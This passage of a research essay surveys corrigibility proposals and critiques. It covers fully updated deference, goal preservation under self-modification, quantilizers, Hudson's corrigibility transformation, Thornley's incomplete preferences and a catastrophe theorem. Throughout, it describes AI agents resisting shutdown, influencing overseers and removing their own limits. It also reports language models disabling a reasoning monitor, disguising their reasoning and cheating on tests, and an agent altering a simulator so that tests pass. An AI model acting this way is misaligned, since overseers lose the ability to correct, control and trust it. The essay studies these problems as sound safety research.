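Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their game has an important limitation, because the agent can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to relying on uncertainty for corrigibility.

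Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It begins making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. The AI then reasons as follows:

1. The programmers' reaction rules out blue paperclips. The other two theories are now equally likely.
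2. The AI scores each outcome from 0 to 1, and each theory gives no value to what the other recommends. If the AI makes only red paperclips or only yellow staples, it has an even chance of scoring 1, so it expects 0.5. If it optimizes the present mixture by making half of each, it also gets 0.5.
3. The programmers know which theory is right. If the AI shuts down and leaves the matter to them, it expects 0.7. They are less capable than the AI, but they will at least pursue the right thing.
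4. The AI can also avoid shutdown, find out which theory is right, and then pursue that one. It expects 0.95 from this, having lost 0.05 to the time spent learning.

If the AI considered only the first three steps, it would shut down. More theories would strengthen this conclusion. With a hundred equally likely and incompatible theories, the AI could expect only 0.01 by guessing, so it would do better to leave things even to rather incompetent people. But having more theories doesn't reduce the value of learning first, as long as the AI can find out which one is right.

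The fourth option can attract the AI before it has learned anything, if it foresees that it will be able to learn. Its choice also depends on its capabilities. If a failed attempt to avoid shutdown would leave it with 0, resisting is worth more than 0.7 only if the chance of success is above 0.7/0.95, or about 74%. A weak AI might therefore let people switch it off for as long as it expects resistance to fail.

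Once an agent has settled on its objective, it can have a reason to weaken human control even if the objective is people's welfare. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) points out that such an agent would have no reason to destroy humanity but might try to influence the few people who can overrule it. Suppose the objective is the total welfare of a million equally well-off people, a hundred of whom control the off switch. Even if the agent had to ruin those hundred lives to gain control of the switch, the total would fall by only 0.01%. Clark adds that the incentive disappears if the agent expects its overseers to correct real mistakes, as in the off-switch game.

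### Uncertainty that never goes away

If learning is the problem, designers might try to give the AI an uncertainty that no evidence could resolve. Arbital's article argues that this would also remove the reason for deferring. The AI defers because it believes people will do different things depending on which theory is right. If so, it can learn which theory is right by watching them. If it could learn nothing about the right theory from people's behaviour, it would have no reason to think they could choose better than it can.

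An agent that is uncertain about its objective and expects no further evidence maximizes an average of the possible objectives, weighted by their probabilities. That average is itself a fixed objective. For example, if the agent gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each, it acts like an agent certain that its objective is ½U₂ + ½U₃, and it has the same reason to stop people from changing that objective.

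*Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* concludes that an agent's caution depends on how much it still expects to learn, not on how uncertain it is. Some of that uncertainty may be permanent. Benavoli and colleagues note that comparisons reveal the order of a person's preferences but not the exact utilities behind them, however many comparisons the agent sees. Once the agent has learned all it can from such evidence, it averages over the utilities that are still possible.

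After that, the agent's behaviour depends on T, the formal target that its estimate approaches as it learns. If T is close to the true objective V, people should be glad to have the agent pursue it. If T is far from V, the agent resists correction just as it would if its designers had given it T from the start. In the paperclip example, every theory on the AI's list is absurd. The AI will eventually learn people's favourite colour and then cover the world with paperclips of that colour. It will also resist any attempt to change its learning rule, since a different rule would lead it to a different target.

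### Whether a well-designed agent should stop deferring

Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied to this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He notes that staying on to gather information is itself an action, so the AI has a reason to ask people first unless it is sure they would find that action harmless. This works if at least one of the AI's theories implies that staying on is worse than shutting down. In the paperclip example neither remaining theory does, so the AI would learn nothing relevant from an objection. Russell considers that example unfair because the AI could reach that state only if its designers had given every sensible objective a probability of zero.

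Russell adds that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that differs by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. This is roughly right if the two objectives differ by at most 0.1% on every available policy, because a maximizer can then lose only about 0.2%. But it could lose much more if they agree on almost every policy and differ greatly on a few, as in the railway junction example. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from human values. With a perfect rule, people could safely leave the AI in charge, but if the designers had left out a line of code, the AI still wouldn't let them add it.

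Ivan Vendrov, who has defended the uncertainty approach, asks whether the AI is right that a shutdown would be bad for people. If the true objective is on its list and its beliefs are accurate, it probably is right, and people have little reason to want it to shut down. If its beliefs are inaccurate, the fault lies in its prior or its reasoning, and such faults could defeat almost any approach to alignment. Vendrov worries more that developers will select AI systems for their ability to get things done rather than for the accuracy of their beliefs. On this view, fully updated deference would combine two familiar problems, a bad prior and competitive pressure, and would not be a separate argument against the uncertainty approach.

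Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that many people value corrigibility because they expect the prior to be wrong, or expect the available data to leave human values undetermined. They hoped uncertainty would protect people in those cases, so assuming a good prior removes the problem they wanted to solve. Christiano still sees some grounds for optimism. An AI may not run out of things to learn for a long time, and research on human preferences might advance quickly enough to keep the AI's current best guess acceptable. An AI might also learn that people want to be able to correct it, without having to learn everything else they value.

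I think Christiano's reply is the stronger one as far as the off switch is concerned.

 

If the designers had a prior that leads to the right objective, they would hardly need the switch. They could also inspect what a less capable system learns from that prior before building anything powerful.

Some researchers accept that an agent should eventually stop deferring. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* says that if the other difficulties of learning human values disappeared, the resulting AI would be "aligned but not corrigible" and would prevent people from shutting it down. Others argue that a good Bayesian should never completely stop being open to correction. If people were suddenly terrified when the agent had been sure they would approve, it should suspect that its hypotheses didn't include the right one and look for new ones. But the agent would have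 this reason for suspicion only if the protest were very surprising. An agent that expects people to be wrong 1% of the time can explain a refusal as one more mistake, as the agent with the 99.99% prior did.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

Designers who want to keep an off switch think they may have made a mistake in building their AI, including in the part meant to handle mistakes. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* asks how to build an agent that has the same doubt about itself. Such an agent would treat its reasoning about its objective as possibly wrong, and would let people observe and correct it even when its calculations favoured going ahead.

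The difficulty is that an agent can take any doubt it can express as a probability and make it part of the objective it maximizes. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its formula for learning human values is wrong. To include this in an expected-value calculation, it needs a second formula for how valuable each outcome would be in that case. It then maximizes the sum of the two formulas, weighted 0.9 and 0.1. This sum is a new formula that may also be wrong, but the agent has no doubts about it as a whole.

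Linking the uncertainty to the programmers doesn't solve this either, because a sufficiently advanced agent could take them apart to resolve its doubts, as the system that scanned a brain did. A commenter on the article suggests giving a high prior probability to objectives that assign enormous losses to all but a few outcomes, so that the agent takes only small steps until it knows more. That might slow the agent down, but it also makes information about the objective more valuable to it, and the agent would stop being cautious once it had finished learning.

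Yudkowsky hopes that corrigibility has a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. Aliens building a corrigible AI, or an AI building another AI, might then arrive at the same principle. Designers could look for it by having an AI imagine that it is prone to errors and is building a second AI, then asking how it would want the second AI to behave. But if nobody can state the principle precisely enough to check it, designers would have to rely on training and testing, and a system that passed every test might apply the principle differently once it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky would therefore use it only as a backup to specific measures such as a suspend button and conservative planning.

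Arbital's article on fully updated deference suggests the decision theory puzzle Death in Damascus as a possible model for this kind of self-doubt. A man in Damascus learns that Death will be waiting for him in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death predicts people's decisions extremely well and has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. If he decides to stay, that is strong evidence that Death is in Damascus, so he should leave. But deciding to leave is strong evidence that Death is in Aleppo, so he should stay. Taking the warning into account doesn't help him, because Death's prediction already accounts for his doing so.

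A corrigible agent would need a similar belief about its objective. Suppose people try to switch it off while it is choosing between U₂ and U₃. It would have to believe that whichever objective it settles on will be the wrong one, even if it reverses its conclusion. Unlike the man in Damascus, though, the agent can also leave the decision to people. If it expects 0 from pursuing either objective and 0.7 from leaving the decision to people, it will shut down. It has no reason to stay on and learn more if it expects to draw the wrong conclusion from whatever it learns.

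Nobody has turned this analogy into a working design. The man has a clear reason to distrust every choice, because somebody has predicted it. A formal version for AI would need to give the agent a similar reason, so that it still expects to be wrong after learning that people want to stop it. Ordinary agents update their beliefs on new evidence and then trust the result. The agent would also have to believe that people will serve the true objective better than it will, and to distrust itself only when they try to stop it, since otherwise it would shut down as soon as somebody turned it on.

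It is also unclear which decision theory such an agent should use. Different theories give different answers about what the man in Damascus should do. Some non-standard theories can represent his situation well, but Arbital's article leaves open whether any of them gives reasoning that designers could adapt for corrigibility. Even if one did, that reasoning would have to persist through the agent's changes to its own code.

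## Whether an agent would keep its limits when it can rewrite itself

An agent that can edit its own code can change both its objective and the rule that limits how hard it pursues that objective. It usually has a strong reason to keep the objective, but no similar reason to keep the limit.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers rewriting itself to make staples. It expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it stays as it is, and 1,000 staples but no paperclips if it rewrites itself. It judges both futures by its current objective, so they score 1,000 and 0, and it keeps that objective. Steve Omohundro argued that every intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue it too. Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that shutdown and a change of goal are nearly equivalent for such an agent, since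 in both cases nothing continues to pursue its current goal.

Now suppose the agent has a limit, such as a rule to sample from ordinary actions, and expects to make only 800 paperclips because of it. A rewrite that removes the limit but keeps the objective would raise this to 1,000. Holding back has no value under the objective, so the same calculation that leads the agent to protect its objective favors removing the limit. Armstrong argued that a satisficer might accept the rewrite because it only checks whether the result is good enough. A penalty written into the objective is better protected, but an agent can keep its penalty and still build a helper that evades it.

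### How tolerance for small losses can grow

Everitt and colleagues studied goal preservation mathematically in 2016. As Tětek and colleagues summarize the result, being able to rewrite itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent, as long as it foresees the consequences of each rewrite and judges them by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent always takes the best action and knows its environment perfectly.

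Tětek and colleagues examined what happens when the agent may take any action whose expected value is within ε of the best. After *t* steps in which it could have rewritten itself, the value it can still expect may fall short by as much as

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor.

The loss can grow like this because the agent discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, the most it can collect from any step onward is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If it lost all of that from step 67 on, the loss discounted to the first step would be only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, just under 0.01. An agent that tolerates losses of 0.01 could therefore accept a rewrite that ruins everything it does after step 66.

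Agents that optimize perfectly with slightly wrong information don't deteriorate in this way. However long it runs, an agent with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 loses at most 0.2 if the error is in its objective, and at most about 1.65 if the error is in its beliefs about the environment. It would reject any rewrite that looked harmful by its nearly correct standards.

This is a problem for mild optimization, which depends on accepting less than the best. But the formula describes the worst case, in which an agent can make any rewrite at any time and nobody corrects it. A real agent might never choose the harmful rewrites, and a quantilizer's rule at least limits how likely it is to choose them.

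### Would a quantilizer build a maximizer?

Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues at MIRI have given very different accounts of whether a quantilizer would remain one. In Arbital's article on mild optimization, Yudkowsky considers the quantilizer's key advance to be that it isn't "just as happy" to become a maximizer, or to build a more powerful optimizer, as it is to keep quantilizing. Demski and Garrabrant write that a quantilizer has "no special reason" to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

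Suppose q = 0.01 and the base distribution assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to building a maximizer in each decision. A quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its probability of building a maximizer is at most one in ten million per decision. Over a million decisions, the risk is at most 10%.

This assumes that building a maximizer takes a single decision. Suppose instead that it takes three steps and that people take each step one time in a thousand, so the whole sequence still has a probability of one in a billion. An agent that quantilizes each step separately could take each with a probability of one in ten, and would then complete all three one time in a thousand. Quantilizing the whole plan would bring the limit back to one in ten million.

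The protection fails if building optimizers is ordinary behaviour, and programmers often write software that searches for the shortest route or the cheapest schedule. If 2% of the ordinary ways to do some job involve building a maximizer, and these rank highest under the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will build one every time. With q = 0.1, it could still do so a fifth of the time.

A quantilizer could also lose its limit gradually. Suppose it maintains its own code, and one in twenty of the ordinary adjustments it could make would halve q. Because a smaller q raises the average proxy score, these adjustments may rank at the top, and an agent with q = 0.01, choosing from the top 1%, could pick one every time. After twenty of them, q would be about one in a hundred million, too small for the guarantee to be worth anything.

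Yudkowsky's comparison with satisficers is therefore correct where building maximizers is rare. But Demski and Garrabrant are right that this rarity doesn't make the agent prefer quantilizing. It would be just as unlikely to build another quantilizer, since people hardly ever build those either. If its work required it to build a successor, it would choose among the kinds of program people normally write, favoring those that score well. So a quantilizer isn't reflectively stable in the strict sense, although it may go a very long time without replacing itself.

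### When a quantilizer revises its own standards

Demski has also explored recursive quantilizers, which revise both their base distribution and their measure of quality. The motivation is that any fixed way of interpreting people's feedback is probably wrong somewhere, so the AI should be able to learn a better one. The options it chooses among are whole question-answering systems, and it works as follows:

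1. People supply a base distribution of question-answering systems and a measure of their quality.
2. The AI quantilizes, which gives it a new distribution of systems.
3. It draws two systems from this distribution independently. It asks one for a safer base distribution and the other for a better measure of quality.
4. It quantilizes again using their answers, and repeats the process until further rounds make no difference.

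The AI draws the systems independently, so no system grades itself. The first round takes people's feedback literally, so a system that ignores feedback should do badly from the start. Later rounds can interpret the same feedback more intelligently, for example by treating a wrong button press as a mistake.

Risk can accumulate when each round samples from the results of the last. With q = 0.1, each round may make a dangerous kind of system ten times as common. If one system in a billion is dangerous at first, nine rounds are enough to remove the guarantee.

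Random errors can also spread. If either of the two systems the AI consults is bad enough, the next system will be bad too. If 0.1% of systems are bad to begin with, about 0.2% will be bad after one round and 64% after ten, even if selection makes no difference.

Demski considered requiring each new system to have a much lower chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps half that of the one before. The total risk would then stay below twice the first system's risk, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. However, the earlier systems estimate these risks, and a single bad estimate can let the total exceed that limit.

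Another possible repair is to sample only small modifications of a system that already works well. The designers would then need dangerous systems to be rare only among those modifications. But a small change can have large effects later. A modified system might answer almost every question as before, yet recommend a measure of quality that results in the selection of a system with the opposite values in the next round. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for this project.

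### Trusting a more capable successor

An agent that wants to keep its limits also needs a way to tell whether a successor will keep them. A successor is usually worth building only if it is more capable than the agent, so the agent can't predict and check all of the successor's decisions. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds, such as how the successor reasons. Demski and Garrabrant describe two difficulties for agents that rely on logical proof.

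Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same logic, the agent has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, makes this impossible for a consistent agent, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The theorem is that if a logical system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. An agent that could prove such a statement for every P could therefore prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe.

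The agent could instead trust its future self without a proof, but this leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that it can wait because it will press the button later, so it never presses it. When Demski and Garrabrant reviewed the subject in 2019, the positive results covered only limited decision rules, such as satisficing.

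Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to prove results about updateless agents, which choose the action they would have committed to before learning what situation they are in.

The counterfactual mugging puzzle illustrates why this matters for self-modification. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it can rewrite itself before the toss, it has a reason to become an agent that pays. An updateless agent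 already pays, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

The simplest theorem concerns an updateless agent that chooses its entire policy at once. The theorem assumes that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. So for any policy that involves a rewrite, another policy behaves identically without one and is equally good. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But because it makes all its decisions at once, it never has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made.

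Demski and colleagues prove a more realistic version for agents that choose one action at a time. Each rewrite may change only one of the agent's other responses, and the theorem requires the agent's separate decisions to be coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will choose red, even though two greens would pay more. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself, so the theorem has to exclude cases like this.

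The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the requirement. If the agent's estimates are wrong by at most ε, it never expects to gain more than ε by rewriting itself. For an agent that keeps learning under certain conditions, the average expected gain approaches 0. However, the average can approach 0 even if large errors keep occurring. An agent that strongly wanted to rewrite itself in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would do so only six times in a million rounds, but one harmful rewrite might be permanent.

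Another drawback of updateless agents is that they need a prior from which to judge their commitments. *coherent care* points out that a decision problem doesn't supply one, and that relying on a prior seems especially problematic when an agent's basic concepts change as it learns.

These theorems don't help mild optimizers much. The agents they cover have no reason to rewrite themselves because they already take whatever action they expect to be best. A quantilizer often takes a lower-scoring action, so it can expect a higher score if it rewrites itself as a maximizer, and the proof no longer works. Even for a maximizer, the theorems rule out only a strict preference for rewriting, so the agent could still make a rewrite that it considers just as good as staying the same.

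### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Since agents tend to protect their objectives but not their limits, designers could try to make accepting correction part of the objective. Hudson proposes a way to do this for almost any goal. In the paper's example, a robot must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request on the way to its target. A button elsewhere disables these requests.

Simple rules produce the wrong behaviour. If the robot can refuse shutdown requests, it ignores them and walks to the target. If it can't refuse, it goes to press the button first. If the reward for shutting down is large enough, it may keep returning to the tile until it triggers a request.

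Hudson's method changes the robot's goal in three steps:

1. It lets the robot refuse any update at no cost, where an update is a change of goal or a shutdown. The robot then has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests.
2. For each action, the robot predicts how much its original goal would gain if it took that action and refused all updates during it.
3. The robot receives this predicted value as its reward immediately, whether it refuses updates or accepts them. It also receives a small bonus, δ, for accepting. It cares only about this immediate reward.

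Suppose that walking directly to the target is worth 10 if the robot refuses updates, but only 5 if it accepts them, because it may have to shut down on the way. Pressing the button first is worth 9 either way. With δ = 0.1, the values change as follows:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
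| Press the button first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now walks directly to the target and shuts down if someone asks it to. It doesn't try to trigger a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to shut down if asked, even if no one asks. It also receives its reward before the action takes effect, so it can't increase that reward by tampering with its own goal.

Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, until somebody sends an update, the transformed agent does as well at its original goal as before, and no other corrigible goal does better. Because the method doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its objective, it should avoid the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent stops deferring once it has learned all it can.

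Hudson tested the method in a gridworld with two shutdown tiles, where the agent was supposed to obey requests from only one. In 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted shutdown 89% of the time when both tiles were active, which is close to the maximum because a request arrived only 90% of the time. Agents trained in four other ways accepted shutdown less than 10% of the time. When the tile it should obey was inactive, the transformed agent always reached its target.

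In a second gridworld, an agent collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit could trigger an update to its goal. The transformed agent accepted about 98% of these updates. An agent given a large reward for being updated accepted about 96%, but it often ignored adjacent ripe fruit to trigger an update.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the instructions also described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time. This is expected, because the method makes an agent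 accept correction but does not fix its flawed goal.

But the models only read a description of the goal. Hudson suggests that training models on the transformed goal would make them learn it more robustly. Also, none of the three test conditions simply told the models to leave the monitor on, so an ordinary instruction might have worked as well.

The main objection concerns successors. In an extended version, the agent can also refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, and it incurs a penalty, larger than anything it could gain, for creating agents that wouldn't accept updates or wouldn't pass that property on. But this version assumes that the designers have a complete list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves open how to define these actions in general and suggests starting with those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. An agent could then use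 a method that isn't on the list, which is the same problem impact penalties had with helpers.

The method also gives the agent no reason not to block an update if doing so wouldn't set back its goals. Designers therefore have to ensure that disrupting the channels for updates would set those goals back at least slightly. The agent might still break a channel by accident, or do serious damage before anyone uses it.

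### Thornley's incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference about when they shut down. Such an agent can prefer one outcome to another if it shuts down at the same time in both, but it doesn't rank outcomes with different shutdown times. Its preferences are therefore incomplete.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between making 2 paperclips before an early shutdown and 5 before a late one would prefer the late shutdown if it could make 6 paperclips before it. An agent with incomplete preferences would still have no preference between the two.

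Suppose an agent may shut down after one hour or two. It can simply work, or it can spend some of its time blocking the off switch:

| Plan | Chance of shutdown after one hour | Paperclips if it stops after one hour | Paperclips if it stops after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 90% | 2 | 5 |
| Block the switch | 10% | 1 | 4 |

A maximizer expects 2.3 paperclips from working (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) and 3.7 from blocking the switch (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4), so it blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each shutdown time. Working produces more paperclips in both cases (2 rather than 1, and 5 rather than 4), so the agent leaves the switch alone.

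Some critics doubt that an agent with incomplete preferences can behave sensibly. It might trade A for B, because it has no preference between them, and then trade B for a slightly worse version of A. Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argues that such an agent is effectively maximizing a utility function over entire histories. Thornley accepts that this description fits any agent, but replies that what matters is whether the agent would give anything up to change when it shuts down.

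The comparison determines which plan to choose only if one plan is at least as good as the other at every shutdown time. Suppose blocking the switch yields 6 paperclips after two hours instead of 4. Working is then better if shutdown comes early, but blocking is better if it comes late. Thornley suggested that the agent should maximize expected utility in such cases. It would then block the switch, because it would expect 5.5 paperclips from blocking and 2.3 from working. Harms thinks such cases will be very common.

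Hudson objects instead that an agent considering each shutdown time separately treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

An agent may also build a successor that lacks its limits. Harms imagines an agent that can create an ordinary maximizer with 55,000 keystrokes, whereas one with Thornley's preferences would take 99,000. The agent has no reason to prevent its own shutdown, but it may build the maximizer because that is quicker. By the time people shut the agent down, the maximizer is running on another computer. Thornley replies that the agent wouldn't use resources to hide what it was doing, and that it would lack the usual reason to resist an instruction to build only corrigible successors. The agent would still have to learn to follow that instruction, which Harms expects to be harder than training an agent to be corrigible in general.

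### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms argued that earlier approaches had mostly treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal. But an agent that also aims to cure cancer, for example, has a reason to avoid being shut down before it succeeds, which could undermine the constraint.

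If corrigibility is an agent's only goal, the agent's tendency to preserve its goals should help keep it corrigible. A successor that escaped people's control would defeat the agent's purpose, so the agent has a reason not to build one. Harms also hoped that a nearly corrigible agent would report its flaws and help people repair them, so that each version would be more corrigible than the last.

The main objection is that nobody has a reliable definition of this goal. Harms proposed a formula for how much power a person has, which the agent would maximize. The formula takes the average of how well the outcome serves a set of values, usually different from the person's real ones, when the person acts on that set. It then subtracts the average of how well the outcome serves the same set when the person acts on their real values instead.

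Harms later found that this formula could lead an agent to ruin the world. Suppose outcomes are worth between 0 and 1. An agent that always does what the person's actions call for might score 1 on the first average and 0.5 on the second, for a total of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another agent obeys only when the person's actions don't match their real values, and otherwise makes the world as bad as possible for everyone. It scores 1 − 0 = 1, so the formula ranks it higher. Since people usually act on their own values, this agent would cause a catastrophe. None of the researchers who had read the proposal seems to have noticed this flaw.

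Harms has also become less confident that developers could correct a nearly corrigible agent step by step. A small change to an AI system can greatly change how corrigible it is, and the next improvement might require an entirely different design. Developers may also run out of visible faults to correct while the underlying causes remain. Using the system could reveal those causes, but with a very powerful AI, that test could be a catastrophe. Harms thinks developers would need a much better theory of how such systems work to know what else to look for.

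At the time of the interview, essentially no experiments had tested the proposal. Harms still considered it the most promising approach if companies insist on building superhuman AI, but called it extremely dangerous and would prefer that they slow down. An AI with no values beyond obedience would serve whoever controls it, however bad their aims. Hudson raises a similar concern about the corrigibility transformation, since whoever controls the update channels could change the AI's goal to serve their own interests.

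## Whether the limits hold as the agent becomes more capable

An agent's limits can stop working even if it never rewrites itself. As it learns more about the world, it finds plans its designers never considered, and some limits work only because the agent can't find such plans. Marklund and colleagues proved in March 2026 that, under certain conditions, an agent with a flawed objective is harmless while it knows little but becomes catastrophic once it knows enough.

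### The catastrophe theorem

The model consists of a designer, an agent and an environment, which determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The designer's true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent instead maximizes a proxy reward that the designer fixed in advance. It knows the environment perfectly, so it always finds the policy that scores best on the proxy. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

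To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues consider two ignorant agents:

- The first knows nothing about the environment or about what the designer wants. An example is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies on the floor. V₀ is the highest expected true reward that such an uninformed policy can achieve.
- The second knows everything about the environment but maximizes a reward unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the whole world to suit a random neural network. Marklund and colleagues assume that its true reward is usually close to 0, well below V₀.

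An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold somewhere between these two levels.

How well the maximizer does depends on how much information its proxy contains about the true reward. If the designer describes the true reward in a message of *k* bits, the proxy can contain at most *k* bits of information about it. To keep a maximizer above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

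D/p bits.

Here p is the agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one for which this average is highest. D reflects how hard it is to pick out a good outcome. It is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one that lands heads with a probability equal to the second agent's average reward plus half a standard deviation.

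In the simplest version of the model, which doesn't use the standard deviation, every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the threshold is 0.5, D is about 4 bits. But if the agent can achieve any particular outcome in only one environment in a million, the designer has to supply about a million alternatives, in case the others turn out to be impossible. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits.

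With less information than this, the maximizer falls below the threshold, which can be as high as V₀. So a perfectly informed maximizer that knows too little about the designer's wishes does worse than the robot on the floor.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less competent agent would struggle to get any change to the software accepted. The company could correct this fault in the proxy, but it couldn't list every other fault in advance.

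### Which assumptions matter most

Four million bits is half a megabyte, which is little information for a proxy learned from large amounts of data. The theorem therefore rules out a safe proxy only if the actual numbers are far larger. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives.

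This estimate assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences aren't independent, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next.

A second version of the theorem allows for some generalization by grouping outcomes into clusters, with the same reward throughout each cluster and independent rewards in different clusters. Here, p is the chance of reaching a cluster rather than a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little if the outcomes in a cluster are all possible in the same environments. But that seems wrong for broad clusters. A competent agent can nearly always keep the lights on in some way, even if it could almost never produce one exact record of the day's events. If p were ½ for such a cluster, the requirement in the earlier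 example would drop from 4 million bits to 8 bits.

The clusters can't be too broad, though, because a world where the lights stay on may still be terrible in other respects. How much information a safe proxy needs therefore depends on how well people's judgements of familiar outcomes extend to strange ones, which the theorem does not establish.

Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can fail even if it includes everything people care about. Suppose a restaurant's owners value customer satisfaction *a* and the number of meals *b*, with V = 2*a* + *b*, but the agent running the kitchen maximizes the proxy U = *a* + 2*b*. If the budget allows any combination with *a* + *b* ≤ 1, the agent gives up all satisfaction to serve more meals, and V is 1 when it could have been 2. If the limit is *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1 instead, the agent provides some of both, and V is about 1.79 out of a possible 2.24. So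 the loss depends heavily on which trade-offs are possible.

The catastrophe theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve, and that the proxy stays fixed while the agent learns about its environment. So the theorem does not cover an agent that keeps asking people about newly discovered options, and Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such agents. They also leave open whether the theorem applies to trained systems that no longer learn, since these may not be maximizing any reward.

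### Why some optimization can be better than none

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λU), where λ is the strength of optimization. The railway agent followed this rule. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above 0 let the agent do better than V₀. If that proxy has too little information to meet the first theorem's requirement, a full maximizer does worse than V₀, so an intermediate strength beats both extremes.

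Suppose two uninformed policies look equally good in advance, but one has a true value of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the proxy is one tenth of the true reward plus unrelated noise. Choosing each policy with equal probability gives an expected true value of 0.5. As λ increases from 0, this expected value initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ, which is 0.1 times the variance of the two values (0.01). The gain is tiny but positive because the noise favours neither policy on average.

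The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. It also concerns a proxy that Marklund and colleagues constructed for it. A proxy that systematically favoured the worse policies would do harm from the start. The theorem also does not identify the best λ, and designers would need some knowledge of the true reward to find it.

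A λ that is mild for one agent may also be too strong for a better-informed one. Suppose λ is 1. If the highest-scoring policy an agent knows has a U of 1, the agent multiplies that policy's probability by about 2.7 before rescaling. If it later learns that some policy has a U of 10, it multiplies that policy's probability by about 22,000.

### What each guarantee depends on

A quantilizer doesn't have this problem, because it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, however high the action scores. This bound doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. However, people will want a more capable agent to do harder tasks, which gives them a reason to lower q.

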